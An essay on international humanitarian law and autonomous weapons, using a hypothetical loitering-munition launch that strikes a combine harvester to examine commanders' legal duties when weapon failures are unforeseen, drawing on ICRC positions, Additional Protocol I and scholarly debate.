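# May a commander launch an autonomous weapon whose failures cannot be foreseen?

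## The launch decision and the law that governs it

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A mine that explodes when a ship touches it fits this definition, and states agreed rules for such mines in 1907. Recent weapons add cameras, radar and software trained on examples. No treaty yet deals with autonomous weapons as a class, so the general law of armed conflict, known as international humanitarian law, applies to them. Under that law, people have to judge whether an attack is lawful, and the person who launches an autonomous weapon has to do so before knowing what it will strike. This judgement is harder when the weapon can fail in ways that the commander has never heard of or that nobody has yet discovered.

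### One launch

In a hypothetical case set in late August, an enemy company with about a dozen armoured personnel carriers is somewhere in forty square kilometres of farmland. The opposing battalion commander has six loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead, circle over an area and dive onto a target once their sensors find one. She launches them at six in the evening. They will strike armoured vehicles inside the area for two hours. Any munition that has found nothing by eight will disarm itself and come down in a field.

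At launch, the commander chooses the weapon, the number of munitions, the kind of vehicle they may strike, the boundaries of the area and the length of the flight. She can also decide whether an operator watches the video feed, ready to abort. She does not decide which vehicle a munition will hit, when or on which road it will hit, or who will be driving past, and the six munitions may produce anywhere from no strikes to six.

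This follows from the way such weapons work. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that the weapon's surroundings partly trigger its strike. The user therefore decides further ahead than with an ordinary weapon and relies on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. A gunner who fires a shell also takes chances, but he has chosen his target. The last human choice with an autonomous weapon is activation, after which the weapon needs no further human action to attack. In the example, activation is the launch at six o'clock.

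From then on, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, a general description such as a shape, heat pattern or radar signal. For the commander's munitions, the profile might be a boxy hull of a certain length with a hot engine at the front. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the laws of war, uses the same idea. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, also lists light, movement, speed, weight and sound among the things a sensor might measure.

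An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines, some loitering munitions, the close-in guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks. It excludes missiles that merely steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that only helps people decide. Boulanin and colleagues had to write a working definition because states had not agreed on one. Five years later Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement, while the American military was pushing AI into its weapons.

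Most autonomous weapons in service are used in simpler conditions than those of the August launch. According to the ICRC, they typically fire at missiles, radars or warships, in places where there are no civilians or where the military has kept them out. Many stay fixed in one spot, and almost all have an operator who can step in while they run. Mines are a harmful exception. The commander's munitions roam over farmland with civilian traffic on it. The ICRC sees military interest moving towards such uses, with more kinds of target and more kinds of place.

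### Who knew about the failure

A failure mode is a particular way a weapon can go wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. Suppose the software in the munitions matches combine harvesters to the carrier profile when the sun is low and the harvester's engine is hot. In late August, these conditions hold for most of the evening. One of the munitions dives onto a harvester and kills the driver.

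The death alone does not make the launch unlawful. Much depends on who knew about the harvesters at six o'clock. A failure counts as known once someone in development, testing, review or use has identified it, even if nobody has told the commander. It is unforeseen if nobody had identified it when the commander launched the weapon. This leaves three situations that raise different legal questions.

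If the commander knew about the problem, perhaps because a test report described it and her staff briefed her, the question is what she did with that knowledge. Could a launch over fields in harvest, at that hour, still count as an attack on the enemy's carriers? Were the likely civilian deaths excessive? Could she have waited for the harvesters to go home, or excluded the farms from the area? Commanders have faced such questions for as long as they have had inaccurate artillery.

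In other cases, someone else knew about the problem but the commander did not. For example, the manufacturer's engineers may have logged it, or a unit on another front may have reported it, but the information never reached her. The question is then what she could have found out with the time and staff she had, and whose job it was to tell her. The ICRC describes the general position as being that commanders must decide on the basis of information from all sources reasonably available to them at the time. So the commander may have done everything the law required of her while her state failed in its own duties, because a state has testers and lawyers who know things that nobody in the field does.

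It may also be that nobody had identified the failure. The tests took place in spring, mostly on roads, and no one had flown the munitions over a harvest. Better briefings would not have helped, since nobody knew about the failure. The legal question is whether a commander may launch at all while some failures remain undiscovered and, if so, how much effort must first go into finding them. Forbidding every such launch would rule out all complex weapons, since all have had undiscovered faults, but allowing every such launch would reward armies for not testing. A failure that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. In this case, testers might have considered that the munitions could be used during the August harvest.

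### The rules on attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 (ICRC edition, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). Their wording matters because some place a duty on the state, others place it on the people who take the decision, and several prohibit an act without naming anyone. The last column below gives the rules of customary law that the ICRC's position paper pairs with them. Customary law binds states outside the treaty.

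| Rule | Article | Whom the wording binds | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48 | The parties to the conflict | 1 and 7 |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Names nobody | 11 to 13 |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Names nobody | 14 |
| Verifying targets, choosing means, refraining from disproportionate attacks | 57(2)(a) | Those who plan or decide upon an attack | 16 to 18 |
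| Cancelling or suspending an attack | 57(2)(b) | Names nobody | 19 |
| Weapon review | 36 | Each state that is party to the Protocol | None cited |

Nearly all of these rules concern "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as acts of violence against the adversary. This definition leaves open whether six loitering munitions make one attack or six, and whether an attack begins when a munition is launched or when it dives at its target. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. It finds support in the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that usually go with an attack arise when soldiers lay the mine, not when somebody steps on it. Others disagree, but if the attack began only at the dive, the person who decides on it would have no duties until after she could no longer decide anything about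 it.

The basic rule is distinction. Article 48 obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. An enemy personnel carrier nearly always meets both conditions, while a harvester at work meets neither. A civilian truck that the enemy has requisitioned is, on the ICRC's account, a military objective only while it carries soldiers, so it could be a lawful target at launch and a civilian object an hour later. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes is in military use,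 Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks and describes three kinds:

- an attack that nobody has aimed at a specific military objective
- an attack with a weapon or method that nobody could aim at one
- an attack with a weapon or method whose effects nobody could keep within the limits that the Protocol sets.

Indiscriminate attacks are liable to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. In a paper on the conduct of hostilities, the ICRC (2020) calls the ban on them absolute and not subject to feasibility. A commander therefore cannot defend an indiscriminate attack by showing that she had no better weapon available.

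The proportionality rule covers attacks on lawful targets that would also harm civilians. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack which "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test is based on what could be expected at the time of the decision. Likely excessive harm therefore counts against the commander even if it never occurs, but a launch does not become disproportionate in hindsight because it caused harm that no one had reason to expect.

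The phrase "may be expected" leaves open whose expectation counts. It could mean what this commander expected from the information she had, what a reasonable commander in her place would have expected, which is the usual standard, or what her state had reason to expect, including the engineers who had logged the harvester problem. The choice matters a great deal when these people have different information, as when the engineers know about the problem and the commander does not. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) uses the same phrase and requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching. That favours reading the duty as resting on people close to the decision, but it does not settle what they ought to have found out.

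The word "incidental" also describes harm to a farmer standing next to a carrier better than harm to a farmer in a harvester that the software has mistaken for one. The mistaken strike fits more naturally under the duty to verify targets or, if the mistake was likely enough, under the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

States have also long disagreed about how much of an operation to weigh at once. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others measure the military advantage of the attack as a whole. On that approach, six strikes that together break up an enemy company could justify more civilian harm than the same strikes judged one by one. The ICRC accepts this only where the strikes are connected, and gives the example of munitions that target the radars of a single air-defence system.

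Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, and to choose weapons and methods so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. A separate provision requires advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, notes that the standard varies from one duty to the next. Verification, for instance, is required only as far as is feasible, while the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack has no such limit.

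The phrase about planning and deciding covers more people than the commander. A staff officer who drew the edges of the area and proposed the two hours also planned the attack. On an ordinary reading, an engineer who adjusted the software a year earlier did not plan it, even if that adjustment is why the harvester burned. Boulanin and colleagues list as unsettled whether the decision to use an autonomous weapon belongs to one person or several and, if several, how their contributions combine.

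Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once "it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An operator watching the video feed might have noticed the harvester in time. If nobody is watching, neither fact can become apparent to anyone, so the provision has little effect once the munitions are in the air.

The state reviews a weapon under Article 36 long before a commander decides whether to launch it. A state that is party to the Protocol must determine, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that the weapon needs a new review if a change alters its function or effects, including a change through machine learning. Article 36 gives the commander no part in the review and does not require anyone to send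 her the results.

### States outside the Protocol

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Protocol I had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. For these states the law comes from custom, meaning what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

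The customary rule against indiscriminate attacks is well documented. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, Rule 12 in its study of customary law, lists the same three kinds of attack as Article 51(4) and applies the definition to civil wars as well. It cites supporting practice by the United States and India and reports no official practice to the contrary. The diplomatic conference adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because it thought paragraph 4 was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader, but later ratified the Protocol without a reservation to that paragraph.

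Bellinger and Haynes (2007), in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross*, welcomed the ICRC study's discussion of the subject and acknowledged the effort behind it, but that falls well short of accepting every rule in it. An American commander has a customary duty not to attack indiscriminately. Whether the ICRC has described each detail of her other duties correctly is more open to argument.

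The legal basis for requiring weapon review is weaker. The ICRC says the duty applies to parties to the Protocol and cites no customary rule that would bind other states. For those states, it calls review a critical tool for ensuring that their forces can fight within the law.

### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A launch can be indiscriminate for two reasons. The first is that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature: nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Biological weapons are the standard example, because a commander can release them over an enemy camp but cannot control where the disease spreads. Customary international law prohibits the use of such weapons, whatever precautions the commander takes (Rule 71 in the ICRC's study). The International Court of Justice has called the principle behind the ban "intransgressible".

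Other weapons are lawful in themselves, but a commander can still use them indiscriminately, depending on the circumstances of the attack. In an ICRC example close to the August launch, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier in an area where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. That attack is indiscriminate, even if the same weapon would be unobjectionable in an empty desert. The choice of target also matters. A target profile based on an enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but one based on utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well match trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

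Different people usually answer the two questions, at different times. The state's reviewers assess the weapon once, in what the ICRC calls its normal or expected circumstances of use, and again if it changes. The commander must assess its use at every launch. A weapon that has passed review can therefore still be the wrong one for a particular launch. If the reviewers had desert and open steppe in mind, their approval gives the commander little assurance about using the weapon over a wheat field.

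The harvester failure looks like a problem with how the weapon is used. It is known to involve a low sun and a hot engine, so a commander who had heard of these conditions could launch in January or after dark. If a weapon's failures followed no pattern that anyone could describe, no choice of time or place would reliably avoid them, which would begin to count against the weapon itself. The ICRC argues that a weapon would likely be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning could change how it works after activation, so that its user could not reasonably anticipate the effects.

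### Legally fragile launches

Some launches are clearly lawful or clearly unlawful. A launch is legally fragile when its lawfulness depends on a disputed reading of the law or on knowledge the commander may be unable to show they had.

The main dispute over how to read international humanitarian law is whether it is concerned only with effects. Boulanin and colleagues describe two camps. One holds that it is, so a military may use any mixture of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. The other holds that the law also requires human beings to evaluate and judge. Suppose the six munitions destroy six carriers and harm no civilians, but the commander launched because her planning software recommended it, without weighing anything herself. The first camp would find nothing wrong, while the second might say she had broken the law.

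Fragile knowledge is a more mundane problem. The commander may believe, correctly, that her munitions are reliable over farmland. But if her only evidence is a line in a manual saying that they passed their acceptance tests, she will struggle to explain afterwards why she expected them to work over farmland on an August evening. The manufacturer may hold the test data, or it may be in a file she isn't cleared to open. There is also no settled standard for what she must know and do. Boulanin and colleagues urged states to spell out what knowledge and conduct they expect of a user who has to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do.

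A fragile launch may well be lawful, and whether the commander has committed a crime is a separate question with its own tests. Not every autonomous launch is fragile. If she had known about the harvesters and launched over working farms anyway, when she had other options, her decision would be hard to defend on any reading of the law. If she had sent the same munitions against the same carriers in January, over a plain that the civilians had left, with an operator watching the video feed, few lawyers would object. The case of the commander who launched in August without having heard about harvesters falls between these two.

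## The case that launching without understanding is unlawful

The commander who launched in August had never heard of the harvester problem. On one view, that can be enough to make her launch unlawful, whatever the munitions hit, because a person who does not understand what an autonomous weapon may strike cannot direct it at anything. The ICRC's position paper sets out this view most fully. Others share the worry behind it. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) reports that numerous bodies have argued against putting AI that nobody can explain into autonomous weapons.

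### From activation to blind firing

The ICRC's argument runs in five steps:

1. An attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation.
2. At activation, the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where or when.
3. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that it is active.
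4. A user who cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects cannot make that judgement.
5. Such a user is firing blind, and the attack is indiscriminate.

The first step is disputed, but the argument depends on it less than one might expect. Whenever the attack begins, the commander is the last person who can assess it, and she has to do so by six o'clock. To reject the argument at this step, a critic has to deny that a human must judge the attack at all.

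The duty to assess every possible strike is demanding. The August launch involves six munitions, two hours and forty square kilometres. The commander must consider a carrier alone on a track, a carrier parked against a farmhouse, and anything else in the area with a boxy hull and a hot engine. She must also allow for relevant changes that she could reasonably foresee, such as villagers driving home at seven. The ICRC thinks a commander can do this only when strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small, because prediction fails as the possibilities multiply.

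A soldier who shoots round a corner without looking does not know whom he will hit. His fire can therefore be indiscriminate even if his rifle is excellent and his bullets hit only enemy soldiers. In the same way, the August launch could be indiscriminate even if all six munitions hit carriers.

A commander accused of carelessness for failing to verify her targets can answer that she had twenty minutes, no engineer and an enemy company on the move, but that answer does not excuse an indiscriminate attack. If her ignorance makes the launch indiscriminate, the launch is banned, and she must find another weapon or leave the carriers alone.

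The argument is also most open to attack here. Article 51(4) does not mention what the attacker knew, and a person can direct a machine without understanding how it works, as a driver can steer a car without being able to explain its gearbox. The best answer is that directing a weapon is something a person does, and she can do it only if she has some idea of where the weapon will go. That seems right when she has no idea at all, but it is less obvious when she has test results, which put her closer to a soldier firing through smoke at a position that scouts have reported.

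### What the user has to know

The ICRC is fairly specific about what understanding involves. The table applies its requirements to the August launch.

| What the user must understand | In the August launch |
|---|---|
| The sensors: what they measure, and how the hour or the weather affects them | Whether a low sun changes how a vehicle looks to the camera |
| The target profile | Which other machines have a hull of that length and a hot engine |
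| The risk of error or malfunction, whether from the design, the surroundings or tampering | Whether the software has ever matched farm machinery |
| The response to deception and countermeasures | Whether the enemy could draw a munition onto a barn with a heated decoy |

The ICRC compares this with what a commander needs to know about non-autonomous guided bombs. She has to know whether satellite signals or a laser will guide the bomb, because false signals can mislead satellite guidance and smoke can block a laser. She does not have to know how to build either kind of bomb. The comparison makes the standard sound manageable, roughly what a good crew manual would contain.

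But the comparison makes the autonomous weapon seem more predictable than it is. Only a few things disrupt a laser-guided bomb, and people have long known what they are. Nobody could predict the harvester problem just from knowing that the munition uses a camera to look for boxy hulls. The commander would need to know how this software responds to a harvester in those lighting conditions, and she could learn that from a manual only if someone had tested it.

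War also makes it harder to keep the knowledge up to date. The ICRC regards autonomous weapons as inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, because hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons are greater dangers in war. An enemy also has a strong incentive to look for failures that the testers missed.

### Weapons that nobody could launch lawfully

The ICRC applies this argument to whole weapons as well as to single launches. It argues that if a weapon's design prevents any user from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, then every launch is made without that understanding, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is particularly concerned with the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow.

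The case depends largely on who fails to understand the weapon. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that opacity can come from the user as well as from the machine. A system's engineers may understand it when a battalion commander does not. Other systems are so large that nobody could trace their workings in practice, and some may be impossible for anyone to understand even in principle. A briefing can fix the commander's own ignorance, so that ignorance counts against her launching the weapon, not against the weapon itself. But a briefing cannot help if the engineers and the state's reviewers are equally unable to foresee what the weapon will do.

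In the body of its paper, the ICRC concludes that a black box which prevents the user from directing the weapon makes it indiscriminate by nature. In the summary, it says only that the lack of control "potentially" has that result. The summary's wording is easier to defend, because people can sometimes predict a system very well without being able to see inside it.

The case is stronger against a weapon that keeps learning after activation. Suppose the munitions could adjust their own software in flight, and began to accept weaker matches after an hour without finding a good one. The munition that dived at twenty to eight would then be running different software from the version that the testers examined and the commander launched, so what she had learned about it would be out of date.

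The ICRC also has doubts about complex swarms, which are groups of weapons that respond to one another and may together behave in ways that none would alone. Users could predict only the probability of each outcome under the conditions that the designers anticipated. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably foresee a swarm's effects on that basis.

Suppose trials found that a swarm chose a military vehicle 97 times in 100. The commander would know how often it went wrong, but not whether the other three targets were tractors or school buses, or whether the errors came at random or always near water. She therefore would not know whether moving the boundary of the area or waiting an hour would avoid them. She also could not infer from the figure how the swarm would behave in conditions that its designers had not anticipated.

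Probabilities can sometimes be enough, however. Any prediction of what a weapon will do is a judgement of probability, including the estimate of civilian harm that the proportionality rule requires. A commander might have all the foresight she needed if she sent a swarm against warships in empty water and its makers had recorded its errors by target, terrain and weather. The ICRC also moves quickly from swarms to the conclusion that "machine learning-based" weapons of this sort would likely be indiscriminate by nature, although swarming and learning in flight are separate features and a weapon can have either without the other. The ICRC's objection is sound where the figures are too coarse to act on or come from the wrong conditions.

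### Legal scholarship on opaque models

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, reach a similar result, starting from why armies want opaque software. Armies automate weapons to gain speed and to keep them working where radio links fail. Many of the places where they want to use them are crowded, changing and hostile. Programmers cannot write a rule for everything that might happen there, so they use models that learn from data, which often perform better but are harder to interpret. The demand for opaque weapons is therefore greatest where a commander would struggle most to foresee what they will do.

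Kwik and Van Engers then consider each stage of a weapon's life. Before a state adopts the weapon, someone has to be satisfied that it is reliable. Drawing on earlier legal writing, they say that a weapon is not adequately controllable, and so is unlawful, if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it could behave unforeseeably. Testers will find it hard to rule out such behavior in an opaque model, because they cannot list every situation in which a complex system may fail.

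At launch, the commander has to weigh what she expects to happen. With an ordinary weapon, she allows for factors like wind, visibility and distance. With an opaque one, she might also have to consider how many other vehicles and people are nearby, and whether they are helping the weapon, working against it or ignoring it. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that she could analyse the software at that point, even if she had the expertise, because lives would already be at stake.

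After a wrongful strike, the state has a duty to prevent a repetition. To do so, it must find and correct the fault, which every other weapon running the same software may share. This duty gives a purpose to the word "explain" in the ICRC's formula. The word otherwise seems to add little, because a commander who could reliably predict a weapon's effects could presumably direct it even if she could not explain them. If the prediction failed, her state might still be unable to correct the fault, but that would breach a different duty and would not make the original launch an indiscriminate attack.

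Kwik and Van Engers reach a narrower conclusion than the argument leading up to it. It concerns "fully opaque" AI, which offers its users no means of interpretation. They accept that opacity comes in degrees, and that some black boxes allow an analyst at least to rank roughly which inputs matter most. They also note that no rule of the law of armed conflict expressly prohibits opaque AI. They are firm about fully opaque AI, though their wording varies. In their introduction, they call it inconsistent with states' obligations. In their closing remarks, they say first that "an argument could be made" to that effect, and then that giving up all interpretability for performance would clearly not conform with the law.

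They ask fairly little of the commander. She needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation in front of her, and they cite a suggestion that knowing how its inputs affect its outputs would probably be enough. By that standard, a munition whose software nobody can read might be acceptable if its makers had carefully mapped what it responds to. They want the makers to do this mapping during development and give the commander the results as instructions she can use.

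### How much ignorance the argument tolerates

According to one sentence in the ICRC's paper, a launch is indiscriminate if the user does not know whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike and, if so, which ones. Read literally, this would make the August launch indiscriminate. It would also make nearly every launch of a weapon that recognises vehicles indiscriminate, because nobody can list everything that might fool such a weapon.

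The rest of the paper is less strict. The user must understand the effects "sufficiently", be able to predict them with a "reasonable degree of certainty", and allow for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". The ICRC also accepts that some difficulties will remain even with a weapon that is predictable enough to use. These phrases would be pointless if any undiscovered failure made a launch unlawful. The less strict reading also fits the ICRC's decision not to propose banning the defensive weapons already on ships and tanks, even though they too can malfunction.

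On the softer reading, it matters whether the commander had good grounds for her beliefs about how the munitions would behave. Suppose nobody had discovered the harvester failure, but the makers had tested the munitions against tractors, lorries and harvesters at several times of day and found no false matches. If the commander launched knowing this, she was wrong about one machine in one kind of light, but her belief was well founded. Now suppose that all the tests took place on roads in spring, and that she launched without ever thinking to ask about farm machinery. She had no grounds for any belief about what the munitions would do in a harvest. The argument has force against this second launch, even though nobody could have told her about the harvester failure if she had asked.

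The argument is less clear when the manufacturer's engineers had recorded a failure but the commander had not heard of it. The ICRC expects commanders to do everything feasible to get the information they need for a meaningful assessment. If she asked and received a false assurance, she has met that duty. But the ICRC's test for indiscriminate attacks depends on what the user can understand and predict, and that rule is not supposed to take account of how much she could feasibly have found out. She might have good evidence that she understood the weapon and still be wrong. Whether she then understood it "sufficiently" depends on whether the word refers to the quality of her evidence or the truth of her beliefs. A rule that people have to follow at the moment of launch works better if it refers to the evidence.

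The ICRC also does not define "sufficiently" with a number. One wrong strike in fifty is a very different risk from one in five thousand, and the ICRC does not say where between them a weapon becomes too unpredictable. Kwik and Van Engers urge the international community to consider what quantitative standard of reliability would be acceptable. Their own article suggests two different standards. Requiring that a weapon have no more than a remote possibility of surprising its user is much stricter than requiring only that a commander have a reasonable understanding of it.

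The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit weapons that are too unpredictable. When it first called for new rules in 2021, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up its recommendations, they would start debating what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". Human Rights Watch (2026) was still pressing states to begin negotiations in November 2026. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, reports that commanders still lack clear guidelines on how far they must understand such systems, while armies are already using them in Ukraine and Gaza. A treaty that simply repeated the word "sufficiently" would leave commanders with much the same uncertainty.

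### Shells, soldiers and dogs

One objection is that all weapons sometimes fail unpredictably. Kwik and Van Engers concede that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, that one malfunction does not make a type of weapon unlawful, and that the law does not penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith but had bad luck. If a gunner may fire a shell that could have a faulty fuse, it seems unfair to demand more of a commander with a loitering munition.

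The comparison with soldiers strengthens the objection, because soldiers are as opaque as any software. Wood (2026) observes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people trust one another without being able to see into each other's minds. Armies also use dogs, which may act against their handlers' wishes. A handler who has worked with a dog for a long time learns when it is likely to misbehave, and may trust it more than an animal psychologist would. If opacity alone made an attack indiscriminate, no commander could lawfully send a platoon to clear a village.

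The reply is that people understand these errors better than those of an autonomous munition and can put bounds on them. A shell that misses usually lands near the gunner's aim point. He knows roughly how far it may stray, so he can check the map for farms within that distance. An autonomous munition that misidentifies a target may dive anywhere in the forty square kilometres, so the commander cannot limit her check to a smaller area. The munition's error depends on how its software processes an object's appearance, not on how close the object is to an enemy vehicle.

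Soldiers make a much wider range of mistakes than autonomous weapons do, but mostly familiar ones. Commanders know that tired or frightened soldiers shoot too soon. A soldier who grew up near farms is unlikely to mistake a harvester for a troop carrier because the sun is low, and if he does, the soldier beside him may recognize it. But six munitions with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same evening.

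Wood and Rebera support this reply, although they broadly favour using opaque systems with care. They imagine software that flags possible threats for security guards. When it flags an unarmed man, a guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing more happens. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, no one makes that check. The users may not know which mistakes could occur or why, so they may be unable to restrict the weapon's use to avoid them.

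Wood and Rebera believe that trained judgement can make up for some of this, provided the user has a minimum knowledge of the system. This is plausible for a commander who has flown the same munitions over the same terrain for months and has learned to recognise when they behave oddly. Her judgement helps much less in the first week of a harvest, because her experience is of empty fields.

Wood and the ICRC disagree less than the talk of dogs suggests. Wood accepts that combatants must be able to control a weapon's effects, and that using a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" one would be impermissible, but he rejects the inference that an opaque weapon is unpredictable. In another article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he objects that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction and define the weapons too broadly. The ICRC's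 definition is broad enough to include sea mines and ships' guns. But its case against launching without understanding applies only where users cannot foresee the effects, so a narrower definition would do little to weaken it.

The reply also does not make every conventional weapon lawful. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb. Kwik and Van Engers note that the international tribunal in The Hague regarded the Orkan as an indiscriminate weapon because it could not be aimed at specific targets in the city. The Orkan's errors were well understood, but they were too large for a city. An autonomous weapon that homes in on military radars might well make fewer and narrower errors than an Orkan or a frightened conscript, even if nobody could fully explain its software. The August munitions are harder to defend because their errors could fall on any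 farm in the area, and their commander had no evidence of what they would do there during a harvest.

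## The case that reasonable reliance on testing is enough

Suppose the August commander had better evidence. Her state's lawyers had reviewed the munitions, testers had flown them a thousand times, and the manual gave their error rate. Like everyone else, she still knew nothing about the harvesters. Several legal scholars have made arguments that would make her launch lawful. Weapons have always failed in ways nobody foresaw, and courts judge a commander on the information she could reasonably have had when she decided. On this view, if she uses a tested weapon in conditions like those of the tests, a failure nobody foresaw is an accident rather than a violation.

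### What a commander could have known

In the autumn of 1944, German troops under General Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. Rendulic feared that Soviet forces would pursue them, so he ordered his men to evacuate the inhabitants and destroy their houses. The pursuit never came. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him and other generals in 1948, in the Hostages case. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that the destruction had been militarily unnecessary. But they acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as he saw it, that the need was urgent. They convicted him of other crimes.

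Lawyers call the principle the Rendulic rule. Wood's article on the principle of distinction takes it from an American army deskbook, which holds that commanders "should be evaluated based on information reasonably available at the time of decision". This goes further than the judgment, in which the tribunal asked what Rendulic could honestly have concluded from the facts as they appeared to him. "Reasonably available" also covers facts that a commander did not have but could have obtained. The case was also about burning property, and the judges were deciding whether to convict Rendulic of a crime, so it offers little guidance on how sure a commander must be before she puts civilians at risk.

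In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the trial judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive harm to civilians.

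Under this test, the commander's honest belief that her munitions were safe is not enough if a reasonable person in her position would have known better. But that person would have the same staff and deadline, and would not automatically know what the manufacturer's engineers had written in their log. So the test supports the usual view that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected.

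Several states made a similar point when they joined Additional Protocol I, but their declarations differ. The United Kingdom declared that commanders must decide on the basis of their assessment of the information reasonably available to them from all sources at the time. Germany ruled out judging them by hindsight. Austria treated the information actually available as decisive, while Belgium included information that the commander could feasibly have obtained. If the August commander never asked about farm machinery, the Austrian wording would help her more than the Belgian. Each declaration shows how that state interprets its own duties and does not change the treaty for other states.

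Because the standard depends on available information, two people can owe different duties towards the same enemy. Wood gives the example of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear that a man is badly wounded and must not shoot him. A pilot strafing the trench from above has no way to tell, and the law does not require him to. This is fair to the pilot, but it creates a risk that armies will reduce their commanders' duties by giving them less information. The words "reasonably well-informed" offer some protection against that, because they describe a person who has used the sources within reach.

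### Faults and careless attacks

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) applies this standard to autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, then lawyers at the United States Naval War College, were replying to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. They argue that weapons from catapults to cyber tools have malfunctioned, and that an autonomous weapon that strays outside its parameters is like a missile that loses its guidance. They see no legal reason to hold it to a higher standard than a weapon that a person operates, which must be used reasonably but doesn't have to be perfect.

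In their view, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could use it discriminately in any of the circumstances it is meant for. A weapon that could not tell a tank from a tractor would not be indiscriminate by nature if its users meant it for tank formations in remote desert. By the same test, neither were the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the war of 1990–91, although they were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at a city.

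The ICRC would call a launch indiscriminate if the user could not sufficiently understand what the weapon might strike. Schmitt and Thurnher quote the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who thought instead that the key to an indiscriminate attack was the attacker's "nonchalant state of mind". On this reading, indifference to what the weapon may hit counts against an attacker, but a mistake alone does not. Unlike a soldier who shoots round a corner without looking, a commander who has studied the test results, chosen her area to fit them and cleared the roads she could clear is not nonchalant, even if she turns out to be wrong about harvesters. This gives the defenders a good answer to the charge of firing blind, though a commander who could have asked about the tests and did not bother might be nonchalant too.

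Schmitt and Thurnher say the same about the size of the harm. If an attacker reasonably expects an attack to kill five civilians and it unpredictably kills fifteen, the attack is proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. They would presumably treat the farmer in the burned harvester the same way, if the commander's estimate before the launch was reasonable.

However, they ask a good deal of the commander before the launch, and they call the order to send the weapon into battle the decisive juncture. She must understand the weapon's range and warhead, and also the judgements its programmers built into it, such as how much doubt about a target is acceptable. Whether her decision was reasonable depends on how many features of the surroundings the weapon can assess, how accurately it assesses them, and how quickly they change. It also depends on how long ago the weapon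 was last programmed, because the longer ago that was, the more likely the weapon is to do something she did not anticipate. If programmers had set up the August munitions from a study of local traffic in May, for example, they would have seen few harvesters on the roads.

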